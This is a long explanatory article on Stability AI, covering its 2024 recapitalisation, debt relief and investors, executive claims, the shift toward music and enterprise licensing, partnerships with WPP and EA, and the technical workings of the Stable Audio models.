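The Information reported that Stability AI was still discussing a sale with at least one potential buyer in May 2024. Later that month, a spokesperson told Reuters that the company had entered "an exclusivity period with a world-renowned technology investor syndicate", according to TelecomLive's *Stability AI in talks to raise money from investor group*, meaning it had agreed to negotiate with no one else for a time. The group included Parker and Akkaraju, and the company announced on June 25 that the deal had closed.

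The investors put in about $80 million. Cloud providers and other suppliers forgave about $100 million that the company already owed them, and released it from about $300 million of future spending.

### Where the figures come from

All three figures come from press reports citing unnamed sources. In its announcement, the company mentioned neither the size of the investment nor any debt relief. The Wall Street Journal reported the $80 million, and Bloomberg and Reuters each attributed it to a person familiar with the deal. The three outlets may all have spoken to the same person.

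The Journal reported that suppliers had forgiven more than $100 million of debt and $300 million of future obligations, according to SiliconANGLE's *Stability AI appoints new CEO and closes funding round reportedly worth $80M* (2024). Complete Music Update's *Stability AI raises new finance, appoints Sean Parker as Chair* (2024) cites almost the same numbers from The Information. The debt figure also fits the nearly $100 million of unpaid bills that The Information had reported in May, before there was a deal to promote.

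The $300 million is harder to account for. The largest commitment in earlier reports was the $75 million AWS contract. The company had also promised to spend much of Intel's investment on Intel hardware, but that round was only about $50 million. Some of the rest may have come from the plan to earn $139 million in 2024 by reselling compute, since Stability AI would have had to rent the machines first.

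It is also unclear which suppliers gave up what. Silicon Canals (2024) names AWS, Google Cloud and CoreWeave, but Complete Music Update names none of them in its summary of the same report. Those three are the most likely candidates, because Forbes had listed them all as unpaid in March. The Journal's headline, quoted in Ben's Bites' *Stability AI says it closed a new funding round*, refers to "some suppliers", so others may have insisted on payment.

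### Why $80 million was not enough

If the investors had simply put $80 million into the company, its suppliers could have claimed all of it and still been owed about $20 million. The investors would then have owned part of a business that had no cash and was losing more than $10 million a month. Paying the old bills and covering a year of losses at that rate would have taken at least $220 million.

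The company also had $300 million in future obligations, equal to about three years of compute spending at the rate in the October 2023 forecast. Together with the unpaid bills, its commitments came to about $400 million, five times the new investment.

With the debts gone, $80 million would have covered a little under eight months of losses at the rate of early 2024. The money would probably have lasted longer, because much of the loss came from compute that the company no longer had to buy. Excluding compute, the October forecast implied a loss of $43 million a year, which $80 million would have covered for about 22 months. The company still needed some compute, so the actual figure was probably between these two estimates.

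The $300 million release was worth less to Stability AI than $300 million in cash, since the company also gave up the compute it would have bought. The suppliers did take a loss on the $100 million, because Stability AI had already used that compute.

### Why a supplier might forgive a debt

When a company becomes insolvent, an administrator or liquidator usually sells the company's assets and pays its creditors in an order set by law. In England, ordinary suppliers are paid near the end, after the costs of the process, secured lenders, some unpaid wages and certain taxes. These suppliers share whatever is left in proportion to what each is owed.

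Creditors would have recovered little in a liquidation. Stability AI's British company had total assets of £12.3 million and liabilities of £55.9 million at the end of 2023, according to figures from Endole. If a liquidator had sold everything at book value and paid all creditors at the same rate, they would have received 22 pence in the pound. This is only a rough guide, because other companies in the group had their own assets and debts.

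The actual return would probably have been lower. Stability AI lost more than $30 million in the three months after that balance sheet, and a liquidator's fees would have reduced it further. A buyer might have paid something for the brand and the models, which company accounts often leave out. But anyone could already download the best-known models, and several of the scientists who built them had left.

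Suppose a supplier was owed $50 million. At a 22% recovery rate, it could have hoped for $11 million from an insolvency, probably after a long wait. Forgiving the bill would therefore have cost it only that $11 million, and it would have come out ahead if it earned more than that in profit from Stability AI's future business. Stability AI was an unattractive customer after running up $100 million in unpaid bills, but $80 million in the bank and new people in charge made it a better one.

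The suppliers probably found the future contracts easier to give up, because they had not yet provided that compute and many AI developers wanted to rent chips in 2024. A cloud company that released Stability AI from its contract could offer the same machines to someone else, and would lose money only if the new customer paid less.

The investors could also walk away, which gave them a strong position. Each supplier would have preferred to be paid in full while the others forgave Stability's debts. The investors' obvious way to prevent this was to refuse to invest until all the largest suppliers had agreed, although no report confirms that they did so.

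All of this is inferred from the accounts and from how insolvency works. The only documented explanation is Akkaraju's. At a Fortune conference in December 2024, he said the new owners had made deals through "alignment of interests" and that the other side had seen that Stability AI was "too important to the ecosystem to fail" (Hays, 2024, *Stability AI’s new CEO, hired six months ago, says business growing*). None of the press reports includes a supplier's explanation.

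Akkaraju's explanation is plausible but flattering to his company. Many people ran Stable Diffusion on rented machines, so cloud companies earned money from its popularity. But if Stability AI had closed, only its future models would have been at risk, because the weights of its existing models were already on other people's computers and would have remained in use. "Alignment of interests" could also mean that suppliers received shares or new contracts in return, but he gave no details.

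### Who invested and what they received

Stability AI named nine investors. Two of them, Parker and Akkaraju, became executive chairman and chief executive, and both joined the board. The venture capital firm Greycroft received a board seat for its co-founder Dana Settle, and Coatue received one for its chief operating officer, Colin Bryant. The other five investors were Lightspeed, O'Shaughnessy Ventures, Sound Ventures, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the venture capitalist Robert Nelsen. The company announced no board seats for these five and did not say how much any of the nine had invested.

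The previous autumn, Coatue and Lightspeed had called for Mostaque's removal and a sale of the company. By June he was gone and new people were taking control, so the two firms had most of what they had asked for. They also had a financial reason to invest again, because their original shares would have been worth nothing in an insolvency and buying new ones gave them a larger part of any recovery. Neither firm has confirmed that this was its reason.

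O'Shaughnessy, whose firm had also invested in the seed round, retired as chairman but remained an investor. The two interim chief executives also stayed, Wong as chief operating officer and Laforte as chief technology officer.

Intel and Supermicro were not on the list, although both had invested a few months earlier. The company had issued at least two sets of convertible notes in 2023. The reports do not show whether these notes turned into shares or lost their value in the rescue.

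### The price, and the losses of earlier shareholders

Neither the price of the new shares nor the valuation is public. The Information wrote that the deal could lower the company's valuation and would probably shrink the stakes of some existing investors, who had together invested more than $100 million.

The Journal reported that the investors had committed the $80 million "to take over the company", which was being "recapitalized". In a recapitalisation, a company replaces its debts and ownership structure, usually by raising new money while earlier lenders and shareholders take losses. Munger, Tolles & Olson, the two men's lawyers, also said in *Sean Parker and Prem Akkaraju Represented by MTO Corporate Team* (2024) that the transaction would bring "new leadership and control".

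If the new investors took control by buying at least half of the company for $80 million, the older shares would have been worth at most $80 million, down at least 92% from $1 billion. The seed investors' original stake, about a tenth of the older shares, would have been worth at most $8 million. They had paid $101 million for it. If the new investors had received 80% of the company, that stake would have been worth $2 million.

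The real loss could have been smaller. Investors can also gain control through special voting rights or an agreement with the largest shareholder, without owning half of the shares.

Mostaque was still the largest shareholder. He had owned at least 75% of the British company, according to corporate filings cited in Bloomberg Law's *Stability AI Is No Longer Controlled by Former CEO Mostaque* (2024). With that many votes he could probably have blocked the rescue, so he must have accepted it or made an earlier agreement that allowed it. His reasons may have been similar to the suppliers', because insolvency would have left him with nothing.

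Mostaque remained the British company's registered controller until October 28, 2024, four months after the rescue. Bloomberg Law reported that he had "given up his controlling shares" on that date. The American company, Stability AI, Inc., became the controller the same day and is now the only shareholder. Mostaque may have exchanged his British shares for shares in the American company, as often happens when a start-up moves its parent company abroad. The filings do not show whether he did, or how much of the business he still owns.

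### Parker, Akkaraju and James Cameron

Akkaraju said in December 2024 that he and Parker had been partners for more than a decade, according to a Fortune transcript. Parker had invested early in Spotify while at the venture capital firm Founders Fund.

Their best-known shared investment before Stability AI was Weta Digital, the New Zealand visual effects studio that worked on the *Avatar* films. Akkaraju became its chief executive in early 2020 and created a commercial cloud service for it, according to Unity, which makes software for building video games. In November 2021 Unity agreed to buy Weta's software tools, technology and engineering team for $1.625 billion. It paid $1 billion in cash and the rest in Unity shares, according to the New Zealand business publication NBR.

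Parker and Akkaraju were among the sellers. The others included the visual effects supervisor Joseph Letteri and a trust owned by the film director Peter Jackson and his partner, Fran Walsh, according to SWFI's *Unity Software to Acquire Weta Digital*. How they divided the money is not public. The sale closed on December 1, 2021. Akkaraju stayed on as head of the effects studio, by then called WetaFX, until May 2022, according to an article on Nordot.

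This background helps explain why the two men were interested in Stability AI and why its managers might have wanted them in particular. They had owned part of Weta, whose software was worth more than a billion dollars to a buyer that wanted to offer it to other artists. The Information wrote in May 2024 that their investment could bring Stability AI closer to media and entertainment companies that might buy its image and video software.

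James Cameron, who directed the *Avatar* films, also had a small part in the rescue. While Akkaraju was negotiating with investors and creditors, he called to check that Cameron agreed the company "was worth looking at". Cameron joined the board that September, Nicol-Schwarz reported for the technology news site Sifted. His support gave the company credibility in Hollywood. But he was judging the technology, and there is no sign he examined the company's accounts.

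### The claims of December 2024

Less than six months after the rescue, Akkaraju told the Fortune conference that the company was growing again. Settle, who appeared with him, called the turnaround "a miracle". Both had invested in the company, which had not yet published accounts for 2024.

Akkaraju said, "We have now a clean balance sheet, no debt, nothing," but three weeks later the British company had liabilities of £65.2 million (about $82 million) and assets of £23.5 million. Its liabilities had risen by £9.3 million over the year, although suppliers had forgiven about $100 million of the group's debts. Either most of those debts belonged to other companies in the group, or new liabilities had replaced them.

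Akkaraju may still have been right about the group as a whole. Besides loans and overdue bills, liabilities include customers' payments for services not yet provided. The British company may also owe money to its American parent, which could have passed on some of the investors' cash as a loan. Such a loan would not appear in the group's combined accounts, because one part of the group would owe it to another. Those accounts are not public, so it is impossible to confirm that the group had no debt.

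Akkaraju also said the business had seen "triple digit growth", but he declined to disclose its revenue. Triple-digit growth means that something at least doubled. This is probably true, since Sacra's estimates imply that revenue rose by 525% in 2024, but the claim doesn't require much revenue. Doubling the $8 million estimated for 2023 would give $16 million, enough to pay for about five weeks of the costs forecast for 2023.

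His third claim was that Apple, which he said was within 90 days of bankruptcy in 1997, had come closer to failure than Stability AI had. The October 2023 forecast contradicts this. Stability AI then had less than $4 million, enough for little more than three weeks even on the most generous figures. It would have needed about $35 million to last 90 days at the forecast rate.

Akkaraju may have been thinking of the spring of 2024, when he was negotiating the deal. Stability AI's cash balance then is not public, but the company had just lost more than $30 million in three months. To last another 90 days, it would have needed about that much in the bank, and its suppliers would have had to keep waiting for the $100 million it owed them. Under English law, a creditor can ask a court to wind up a company that cannot pay its debts when they fall due. Stability AI had been missing payments since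 2023, so it was probably closer to bankruptcy than Apple had been.

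## How the business changed under Prem Akkaraju

A few weeks after the rescue, Stability AI still called itself a "leading imaging, language, code and audio generative AI company". By March 2025, when Stability AI (2025) announced a partnership with the advertising group WPP, the company had dropped language and code from its description and called itself "open and multi-modal". That October it described itself as "independent and multi-modal". In August 2026, Stability AI (2026) claimed to lead in "purpose-built AI products for professional creatives across music, gaming, and entertainment".

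These advertising phrases roughly match what the company did. It stopped promoting models for text and code, where it had been competing with much richer companies such as OpenAI, and concentrated on media. It still publishes the weights of some new models, including its 2026 music models, but no longer presents openness as its main selling point.

Akkaraju also brought in people who knew the film business. Hanno Basse, whom the company called an entertainment industry veteran, replaced Laforte as chief technology officer in 2024, according to Stability AI's *News & Updates*. Robert Legato, who worked on the visual effects for *Titanic* and *Avatar*, joined in 2025 as "chief pipeline architect". In visual effects, a pipeline is the series of programs and people that a shot passes through before it is finished. At a conference in September 2026, Akkaraju said he found it "incomprehensible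 creating creator tools without creators" (Cheng (2026), in *Stability AI CEO*).

### A looser licence

Stability AI announced the image model Stable Diffusion 3 Medium shortly before the rescue. Users disliked both the quality of its pictures and its commercial licence, which limited how many images they could generate. Soon after Akkaraju took over, the company admitted that the licence had "caused some confusion and concern in the community" and replaced it, Digital Trends reported. It also promised to improve the model.

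The replacement, the Community License, is still in force. It lets individuals and organisations with up to $1 million in annual revenue use the models commercially for free, with no limit on the number of images. Those with higher revenue must buy an Enterprise licence for commercial use, at a negotiated price. Research is free regardless of revenue, according to Stability AI's *Select a license*.

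All of a company's revenue counts toward the $1 million. A furniture maker with sales of $5 million would have to pay to use Stable Diffusion for its catalogue, while a design studio earning $900,000 entirely from Stable Diffusion images would not. The licence text reproduced by ScanCode LicenseDB also includes the revenue of affiliated companies in the total, so a business can't avoid paying by splitting in two. Internal use also counts as commercial.

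This meant giving up the $20 a month that small businesses had paid under the membership scheme introduced in December 2023. It was probably a small sacrifice. Even 10,000 paying members would have brought in only $2.4 million a year, and small developers are useful to the company because they build add-ons that make its models more attractive to larger customers.

Commercial users have to register, but the rule is hard to enforce because Stability AI cannot easily see what someone does with a model on their own computer. Large companies are more likely to comply, since they have lawyers and more to lose from a lawsuit. They also have a free alternative in the original Stable Diffusion, whose licence allows commercial use without a revenue limit.

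Stable Diffusion 3.5 followed that autumn under the new licence. In a Hugging Face discussion titled *Incorrect statement on website related to Stability AI Community License*, one user complained that the company claimed "open source principles" while restricting use by businesses with more than $1 million in revenue. The user was right about the term. The Open Source Initiative's widely used definition doesn't allow an open source licence to exclude a group of users or a kind of business, so "open weights" is more accurate.

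One complaint is weak evidence of how users in general received the model. Amazon offered the largest version to its cloud customers, and Nvidia helped to make the 3.5 models run twice as fast on its graphics cards with 40% less memory, according to Stability AI's *News*. Both companies evidently thought people would use the models. But the licence page, updated in 2026 to include the new music models, still lists 3.5 as the main image suite, so it has gone a long time without a successor for such a fast-moving field.

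### Where the money comes from

Stability AI now has at least five sources of income, but it does not publish how much each one brings in.

When Akkaraju spoke at the Fortune conference in December 2024, the company was focusing on its API and licensing, Hays reported. API customers pay in credits. According to Sacra, enlarging a picture costs 2 credits with the fast method and 60 with the "creative" one, and generating audio from a written prompt costs 20. The company pays for compute each time a customer uses the API, but it can set each price above that cost.

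Customers can also reach the models through Amazon Bedrock, which offers many companies' AI models on Amazon's cloud, AWS. Bedrock had three of Stability AI's image models by September 2024 and added Stability AI's image-editing services a year later. AWS, the largest of the unpaid suppliers that Forbes had named, was therefore selling Stability AI's models within three months of the rescue. This gives some support to Akkaraju's claim that suppliers had agreed to help because of an "alignment of interests". How the two companies divide the income is not public.

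A business that wants to keep its data on its own machines can buy the Enterprise licence instead. The customer then pays for the compute, so nearly all of the fee can go to Stability AI's research and salaries. Enterprise licensing could be the most profitable part of the business if enough large companies think the models are worth paying for.

The company has had less success with subscriptions. It sold the image editor Clipdrop to Jasper before the rescue. On April 8, 2026, it tried again with Brand Studio, a service for marketing teams (Hiller, 2026, *Stability AI Launches Brand Studio Platform for Enterprise Creative Teams*). A team can customise a model to its brand's style, edit small parts of a picture, and have the software turn a written brief into a series of production steps. Brand Studio has a free version and a paid Enterprise plan.

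Brand Studio also chooses a model for each task, and The Decoder reports that it can choose other companies' models as well as Stable Diffusion. This is sensible for customers, who mostly care about the picture. It also suggests that Stability AI no longer expects its own image models to be the best at everything. The company presumably has to pay for using outside models, which leaves it a smaller margin.

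By December 2026, the only application in the main menu of Stability AI's website was Stable Audio, its service for making music and sound. DreamStudio, which had been in the menu in April, was gone, and the newer Brand Studio was not listed either. The company may still offer both, but it no longer featured them prominently.

Large partners are potentially a fourth source of income. Stability AI develops models and tools jointly with WPP, the games publisher Electronic Arts (EA), Universal and Warner, but has not said what any of them pays. All four also own shares in the company, which gives them a reason to keep it going, so any fees they pay are weaker evidence of demand than fees from unconnected customers.

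Finally, enterprise customers can pay extra for consulting or for a model trained to their requirements, and the company plans to spend part of its Series B money on expanding this work. Adapting an existing model for one client usually takes far less compute than training a new one. But each new client needs staff, so costs rise with revenue in a way that they do not for licences.

Together these make a more ordinary business than the one in the October 2023 forecast, which relied on reselling compute. Customers now pay for models, software or labour that Stability AI provides itself, though this does not show whether they pay enough to sustain the business.

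### WPP and Electronic Arts

WPP, which owns Ogilvy and other advertising agencies, announced its partnership with and investment in Stability AI on March 5, 2025. It planned to build Stability AI's image, video, 3D and audio models into WPP Open, the software its agencies use to develop campaigns, so that staff could test ideas with them. The two companies also planned to do research together. WPP (2025) mentioned work for streaming services and "immersive storytelling" as well.

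WPP did not disclose how much it invested. Its chief executive, Mark Read, mentioned WPP's annual spending of £300 million on AI and technology, but described the investment in Stability AI as separate from it. Tech.eu's *Ad giant WPP invests in Stability AI* (2025) cites sources who said the money extended the $80 million round of 2024. But Sifted's *Stability AI seeks to steady ship with fresh fundraise from WPP* (2025) cites earlier reports that the company had raised $50 million in 2024 and wanted another $30 million. These add up to $80 million, so the well-known figure for the rescue may have been a target that the company had not yet reached in June 2024. Stability AI has never published a breakdown.

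EA (2025) announced its own partnership on October 23, 2025. The first project is to speed up making materials for physically based rendering, a standard technique in modern games. To show a rusty metal door, for example, a game needs a picture of the rust and data on how rough and how metallic each part of the surface is, so that it can calculate how the door looks in sunlight or torchlight. Artists normally make several matching images to hold this information. The partners want AI to generate textures that keep their colours and respond correctly to light in any setting.

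Their second, more ambitious project would let an artist preview an entire 3D environment by writing a series of prompts. This could help a team reject bad ideas before spending weeks building them. Stability AI said it would place its 3D researchers with EA's artists and developers.

EA had good reasons to be interested. Stability AI said that three of its models were among the ten most-liked image-to-3D models on Hugging Face. Likes come mainly from developers and do not show that a model is ready for a commercial game, but they suggest that the 3D team was respected.

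Press reports from August 2026 describe the deal as one to build models on EA's catalogue and intellectual property. Stability AI's announcement mentions jointly developed models, tools and workflows, but not training on EA's games. The agreement may allow such training, or reporters may have confused EA's deal with Warner's.

Neither partnership has led to any published results, such as a finished game that used the tools or a measurement of the time they saved. WPP has had about a year and a half, long enough to run many campaigns, so the lack of published results is a little discouraging. EA's tools have had less time, and large games take years to make. EA bought shares ten months after the partnership began, which is the best sign that it is satisfied.

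### From London to Los Angeles

By March 2025, nine months after the rescue, Stability AI was issuing announcements from Los Angeles. By August 2026 it had closed its London office, according to Tech.eu's *Stability AI raises $76M, with Warner and Sony investing*. Being in Los Angeles put the company close to the film studios and record companies it wanted as customers.

It also meant that many of the British staff lost their jobs. In one round of layoffs, the company told all "non-essential" employees in the UK to leave, and a source told Sifted that this was the "majority" of the team there. The British company's accounts show 59 employees for 2024, up from 45 for 2023, but this does not mean that London was growing, because the 2024 accounts cover a group of companies and the earlier ones may not have. British accounts also normally give a yearly average, which would hide much of the effect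 of layoffs late in the year.

The British company still exists. According to Endole, Akkaraju and Christian Dowell, an American lawyer, became directors in February 2025. The third director is O'Donoghue, one of the executives whose pay Coatue questioned in 2023.

Stability AI does not publish how many people it employs. AI Magazine's *Top 10* (2026) gave 184 in February 2026, and Distill Intelligence's *Latest Stability AI News & Updates* put the figure between 175 and 200 that spring. The layoffs of April 2024 had probably left it with about 180. If these estimates are right, the company is about the same size as just before the rescue, with more of its staff in the United States.

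Stability AI does not publish revenue for the whole group. The best available figure is still the £43.9 million of turnover in its British accounts for 2024, which may include payments from the American parent. The British accounts for 2025 were due by September 30, 2026. They will be the first to allow a year-on-year comparison, because the 2023 accounts gave no turnover.

### Is Stability AI now a music company?

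In October 2026, Parker presented Stability AI as a future maker of standard tools for music professionals (24matins' *Stability AI se relance dans la musique avec Sean Parker aux manettes* (2026)). A few days earlier, Akkaraju had predicted that within a year its tools would be essential to making all music. But the company had also named gaming and entertainment in its August announcement, and its website still offers models for images, video and 3D.

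The table shows the main releases and partnerships since the rescue. WPP appears under images, although its agreement covers all three areas.

| Area | Releases | Partners |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Stable Diffusion 3.5 (2024), editing services on Amazon Bedrock (2025), Brand Studio (2026) | WPP, Amazon |
| Video and 3D | Stable Virtual Camera (2025), Stable Video 4D 2.0 (2025) | EA |
| Music and sound | Stable Audio Open Small (2025), Stable Audio 2.5 (2025), Stable Audio 3.0 (2026) | Arm, Universal, Warner |

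Until the autumn of 2025, music was one of the company's several interests. That year it released Stable Virtual Camera, which generates video and lets users control the camera's position in 3D, and Stable Video 4D 2.0, which uses a video of a moving object to generate views of it from other angles. Both products, like the appointments of Legato and Cameron, were closer to Akkaraju's background in visual effects than to Parker's in music.

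The business then shifted toward music. Universal became a partner in October 2025 and Warner in November, and the most important new models of 2026 were for music. Three of the six new investors in the Series B were record companies. Brand Studio is the main exception, but it is software built around existing models, some from other companies.

In April 2026, Stability AI's website listed its models in the order image, video, audio and 3D, with separate entries for brand style and product photography. By December, it had dropped those two entries and put audio first, and the home page opened with an invitation to "shape the sound you're after". Further down, the page still advertised image tools for marketing, 3D models for games, and software to help film-makers with storyboards and colour.

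People also still use the older image models in large numbers. The company counted more than 270 million downloads of its models in March 2025 and more than 350 million of Stable Diffusion alone in August 2026. Most of those downloads earn it nothing, but they remain the main reason developers have heard of the company.

Music appears to have been Stability AI's first priority since about the spring of 2026. Calling it a music company would still be inaccurate, because its main projects with EA are in 3D and much of what it sells is for making images. Revenue by product would be better evidence, but the company does not publish it. Music probably made up only a small part of the revenue reported for 2024, since the agreements with Universal and Warner were still a year away and the API and licensing business had been built around Stable Diffusion.

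## How the Stable Audio models make music

Stable Audio is Stability AI's family of models for music and sound effects. A user writes a prompt, such as "slow piano with soft strings", chooses a length and receives a stereo recording. The models use latent diffusion, as Stable Diffusion does for pictures. The latest version, Stable Audio 3.0, can make more than six minutes of music in under two seconds on a data-centre chip, but it cannot produce singing.

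### Compressing the sound

A digital recording is a list of measurements of a sound wave, called samples. The usual standard for music is 44,100 samples per second for each channel, so three minutes of stereo contains 180 × 44,100 × 2 = 15,876,000 numbers. That is far too many for a transformer, the type of neural network Stable Audio 3.0 uses to generate music. A transformer compares every position in a sequence with every other, so doubling the sequence's length quadruples the number of comparisons. If each of the 7.9 million moments in a three-minute track had its own position, every layer of the network would have to make about 63 trillion comparisons.

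An autoencoder shortens the sequence. It is a pair of networks, an encoder and a decoder, like the pair in Stable Diffusion. Engineers train the two together so that the rebuilt recording sounds as close as possible to the original. Parker, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *SAME*, describe the autoencoder behind Stable Audio 3.0. (The first author is the researcher Julian Parker, not the company's chairman, Sean Parker.)

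The encoder first cuts the sound into patches of 256 samples per channel, each lasting about six thousandths of a second. It then adds an empty position to every group of 16 patches, and transformer layers gather information from the nearby patches into that position. The encoder keeps only the added positions. Each holds 256 numbers and covers 4,096 samples per channel, a little under a tenth of a second.

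Three minutes of stereo audio becomes a sequence of 1,938 positions, which together contain 496,128 numbers. This is one thirty-second of the original data, but the sequence is 4,096 times shorter, so the number of comparisons falls from 63 trillion to fewer than four million.

Stable Audio 2.0 used about 21.5 positions per second, with 64 numbers in each, according to *Stable Audio Open* (2024). At that rate, three minutes of audio takes 3,876 positions and 248,064 numbers. The new autoencoder therefore describes the same audio with twice as many numbers in half as many positions, so the transformer makes a quarter as many comparisons.

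The autoencoder must reconstruct audio accurately, but it must also produce compressed numbers that another network can learn to generate. Parker and colleagues therefore gave the encoder extra tasks during training. Simple networks had to read the pitches and the left-right balance from the compressed numbers, and a small diffusion model had to learn to generate those numbers. When these networks did badly, the training software adjusted the encoder.

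The researchers compared this design with an older type of autoencoder that shortened the sequence only a quarter as much. The older type rebuilt recordings more accurately, with an error of 0.098 compared with 0.109 for the new design. But a music model trained on the new design's output scored higher on an automatic rating of musical quality, at 3.87 compared with 3.19. The training runs were short, so the exact scores matter less than which design did better. Slightly less accurate compression can lead to better music if its output is easier for the generator to learn.

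In a listening test, 12 people rated rebuilt recordings against the originals on a scale of 0 to 100. The larger version of the autoencoder averaged 82.2, ahead of 77.6 for its closest competitor and 73.3 for the one in Stable Audio Open, an earlier model. Unaltered recordings scored 97.6 and a low-quality MP3 scored 30.9. The margins of error were around 17 to 21 points, so the lead over the competitors is uncertain. The smaller version, designed for laptops and phones, scored 66.1. The smallest Stable Audio 3.0 models use its decoder for everything they generate, which limits how good they can sound.

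### Learning to remove noise

Evans, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Audio 3*, describe the network that generates the compressed sound. In training, software mixes a compressed real recording with random noise:

xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + tε

Here x₀ is the compressed recording and ε is random noise of the same size, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The number t sets the amount of noise in the mixture xₜ, which goes from the clean recording at t = 0 to pure noise at t = 1.

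The network estimates v = ε − x₀, the difference between the noise and the recording. Training adjusts its weights to make this quantity, L, as small as possible on average:

L = (1/N₁) Σᵢ ‖uᵢ − vᵢ‖² + (1/N₂) Σⱼ ‖uⱼ − vⱼ‖²

The network calculates its estimate, u, from xₜ, t and a set of instructions: the prompt, the length and any existing audio to preserve. The first sum covers the N₁ positions that the model must create, numbered by i. The second covers the N₂ positions of existing audio, numbered by j. The double bars and the small 2 mean that the 256 differences at each position are squared and added up. Averaging the two groups separately stops a long stretch of existing audio from outweighing a short gap. When the model creates a whole track, there is no existing audio, so the second sum disappears.

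This method is called flow matching. Subtracting t × v from xₜ gives x₀, so a perfect estimate of v would produce clean music in one step. But many different pieces fit the same prompt and noise, and the estimate with the smallest squared error is an average of them, which sounds blurred. So after this first stage of training, the model needs 50 to 100 small steps to produce a good result.

Stability AI reduced the number of steps to eight with two further training stages. In the first, a frozen copy of the model generates tracks in 15 steps, and the working copy learns to jump from any point in that process straight to the end. This is fast, but it still relies on squared error, which loses fine detail.

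The last stage, adversarial post-training, adds a second network called a discriminator, which compares a real recording with a generated one made from the same prompt. The discriminator learns to score the real recording higher, while the generator learns to make its own recording score higher. The discriminator also learns to distinguish recordings paired with their own prompts from recordings paired with the wrong ones, which discourages it from judging sound quality alone. Novack, Evans and colleagues developed the technique on Stable Audio Open in *Fast Text-to-Audio Generation with Adversarial Post-Training* (2025). Their model generated about 12 seconds of stereo audio in 75 milliseconds on an Nvidia H100 chip.

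The extra training cut the number of steps the largest Stable Audio 3.0 model needed to make a two-minute track from 50 to eight, and the time from 3.9 seconds to 0.81. The output was also closer to real music on the main automatic score. Making the track in a single step took 0.28 seconds, but the results were much worse.

### Making a three-minute track

When a user asks for a track, the software first works out how many positions it needs:

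n = ⌈(d + 6) × 44,100 ÷ 4,096⌉

Here n is the number of positions, d is the requested length in seconds, and the brackets mean rounding up. The extra six seconds leave room for the music to end naturally. For a three-minute piece, n is 2,003, and the software fills these positions with 512,768 random numbers.

A separate language network, T5Gemma, converts the prompt into 256 lists of numbers. In each layer of the transformer, every position in the track draws on the parts of the prompt most relevant to it. The transformer receives the requested length both alongside the prompt and as an adjustment to its layers. It also has 64 extra positions, not tied to any moment in the track, where it can store information about the whole piece.

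The transformer then estimates the clean track, and the software mixes the estimate with fresh noise, a little less than before. It repeats this eight times. The fresh noise gives the model a chance to correct its early mistakes. The more usual method starts each step from the result of the last one, including any errors in it.

Finally, the decoder expands each position into 4,096 samples per stereo channel, and the software can trim the spare seconds from the end.

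### From 95 seconds to six minutes

The first Stable Audio came out in September 2023, according to The Decoder's *Stability AI launches Stable Audio 3.0 with up to six-minute tracks*. The table shows how the models have developed since. AudioSparx is a stock music library, and Creative Commons is a set of standard licences that let creators offer their work for public reuse.

| Model | Released | Longest output | Weights | Training data |
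|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Audio | September 2023 | 95 seconds | Closed | AudioSparx |
| Stable Audio 2.0 | April 2024 | 3 minutes | Closed | AudioSparx |
| Stable Audio Open | Summer 2024 | 47 seconds | Open | Creative Commons |
| Stable Audio Open Small | May 2025 | 11 seconds | Open | Creative Commons |
| Stable Audio 2.5 | 2025 | 3 minutes 10 seconds | Closed | AudioSparx |
| Stable Audio 3.0 Small (music or effects) | May 2026 | 2 minutes | Open | AudioSparx and Creative Commons |
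| Stable Audio 3.0 Medium | May 2026 | 6 minutes 20 seconds | Open | AudioSparx and Creative Commons |
| Stable Audio 3.0 Large | May 2026 | 6 minutes 20 seconds | Closed | AudioSparx and Creative Commons |

*Fast Timing-Conditioned Latent Audio Diffusion* (2024) describes the first model, which took timing information as well as a prompt, so users could ask for pieces shorter than 95 seconds. The second model used half as many positions per second and replaced the older type of network with a transformer. *Long-form music generation with latent diffusion* (2024) describes an experimental version that made pieces of up to 4 minutes 45 seconds in 13 seconds on one graphics processor, though the product was limited to three minutes.

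Before Stable Audio 3.0, the open-weight models could make only very short clips. Stable Audio Open was also worse at music than Stability AI's closed models. The paper *Stable Audio Open* compared the models on 47-second clips and scored the open model's difference from real music at 99.7, against 72.2 for Stable Audio 2.0 (lower is better). Meta's open model MusicGen scored 194.0 and matched prompts less well, but it did better on a third measure. Stable Audio Open Small, which Stability AI made with the chip designer Arm, could run on a phone. Novack and colleagues found that it took about seven seconds to generate a 12-second clip on a mobile device.

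Stability AI released Stable Audio 3.0 on May 20, 2026, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Stability AI launches new audio models that can generate 6-minute music tracks*. It has four models in three sizes, because Small has separate versions for music and sound effects. Evans and colleagues found that training the small model on both made its music less coherent. Medium and Large handle both. The transformer has 459 million weights in Small, 1.4 billion in Medium and 2.7 billion in Large, not counting the autoencoder.

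On an Nvidia H200, a data-centre chip, Medium makes its longest track in 1.31 seconds and Large in 1.80. Small takes 5.9 seconds to make two minutes of music on the main processor of a MacBook Pro with Apple's M4 chip, or 3.1 seconds when it also uses the laptop's other processors. Medium needs about 6.5 gigabytes of graphics memory, slightly less than the first Stable Diffusion needed in 2022. Large needs nine gigabytes, so it would also run on many home computers. Stability AI therefore probably keeps Large's weights closed for commercial reasons. It sells access to the model through its API and lets enterprise customers run it themselves.

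Version 3.0 also generates short sounds more efficiently. Stable Audio 2.5 always generates 190 seconds and fills the unwanted part with silence, so a 20-second clip takes as long as a full track. Forcing it to generate only 20 seconds made the quality collapse. The researchers trained 3.0 on recordings of many lengths and excluded the padding from its calculations. The time saved is small on the H200, where Medium takes 0.62 seconds to make a 20-second clip and 2.5 takes 0.85. The saving is much larger on the MacBook's main processor, where Small can make a five-second sound in 0.7 seconds.

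The new models can also edit existing audio. A user can replace one or several sections of a recording at once, or extend the recording past its original ending. The encoder compresses the recording, the software blanks out the part to replace, and the transformer fills the gap based on the music around it. A fifth of the model's training examples involved filling gaps instead of creating a whole track.

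Stability AI also published instructions for LoRA training in *Meet Stable Audio 3.0*. LoRA adds a small set of new weights to a model and trains only those, so a musician can adapt Small or Medium to their own recordings without the expense of retraining the whole model.

Julian Parker, who worked on the models from 2.0 to 3.0, has since left for Spotify, Music Business Worldwide reported. He wrote the 3.0 paper with six others, so his departure is a much smaller loss than that of Stable Diffusion's creators in 2024.

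### How good the music is

Stability AI's researchers tested Stable Audio 3.0 on 424 written descriptions of instrumental music from the Song Describer Dataset, a public collection. Fourteen people rated samples for overall quality, match to the prompt and musicality, meaning coherent melodies and harmonies. The table gives the average ratings for two-minute tracks (higher is better), two automatic scores and the time each model needed on an H200. ACE-Step 1.5 and DiffRhythm 2 are open-weight models from other developers.

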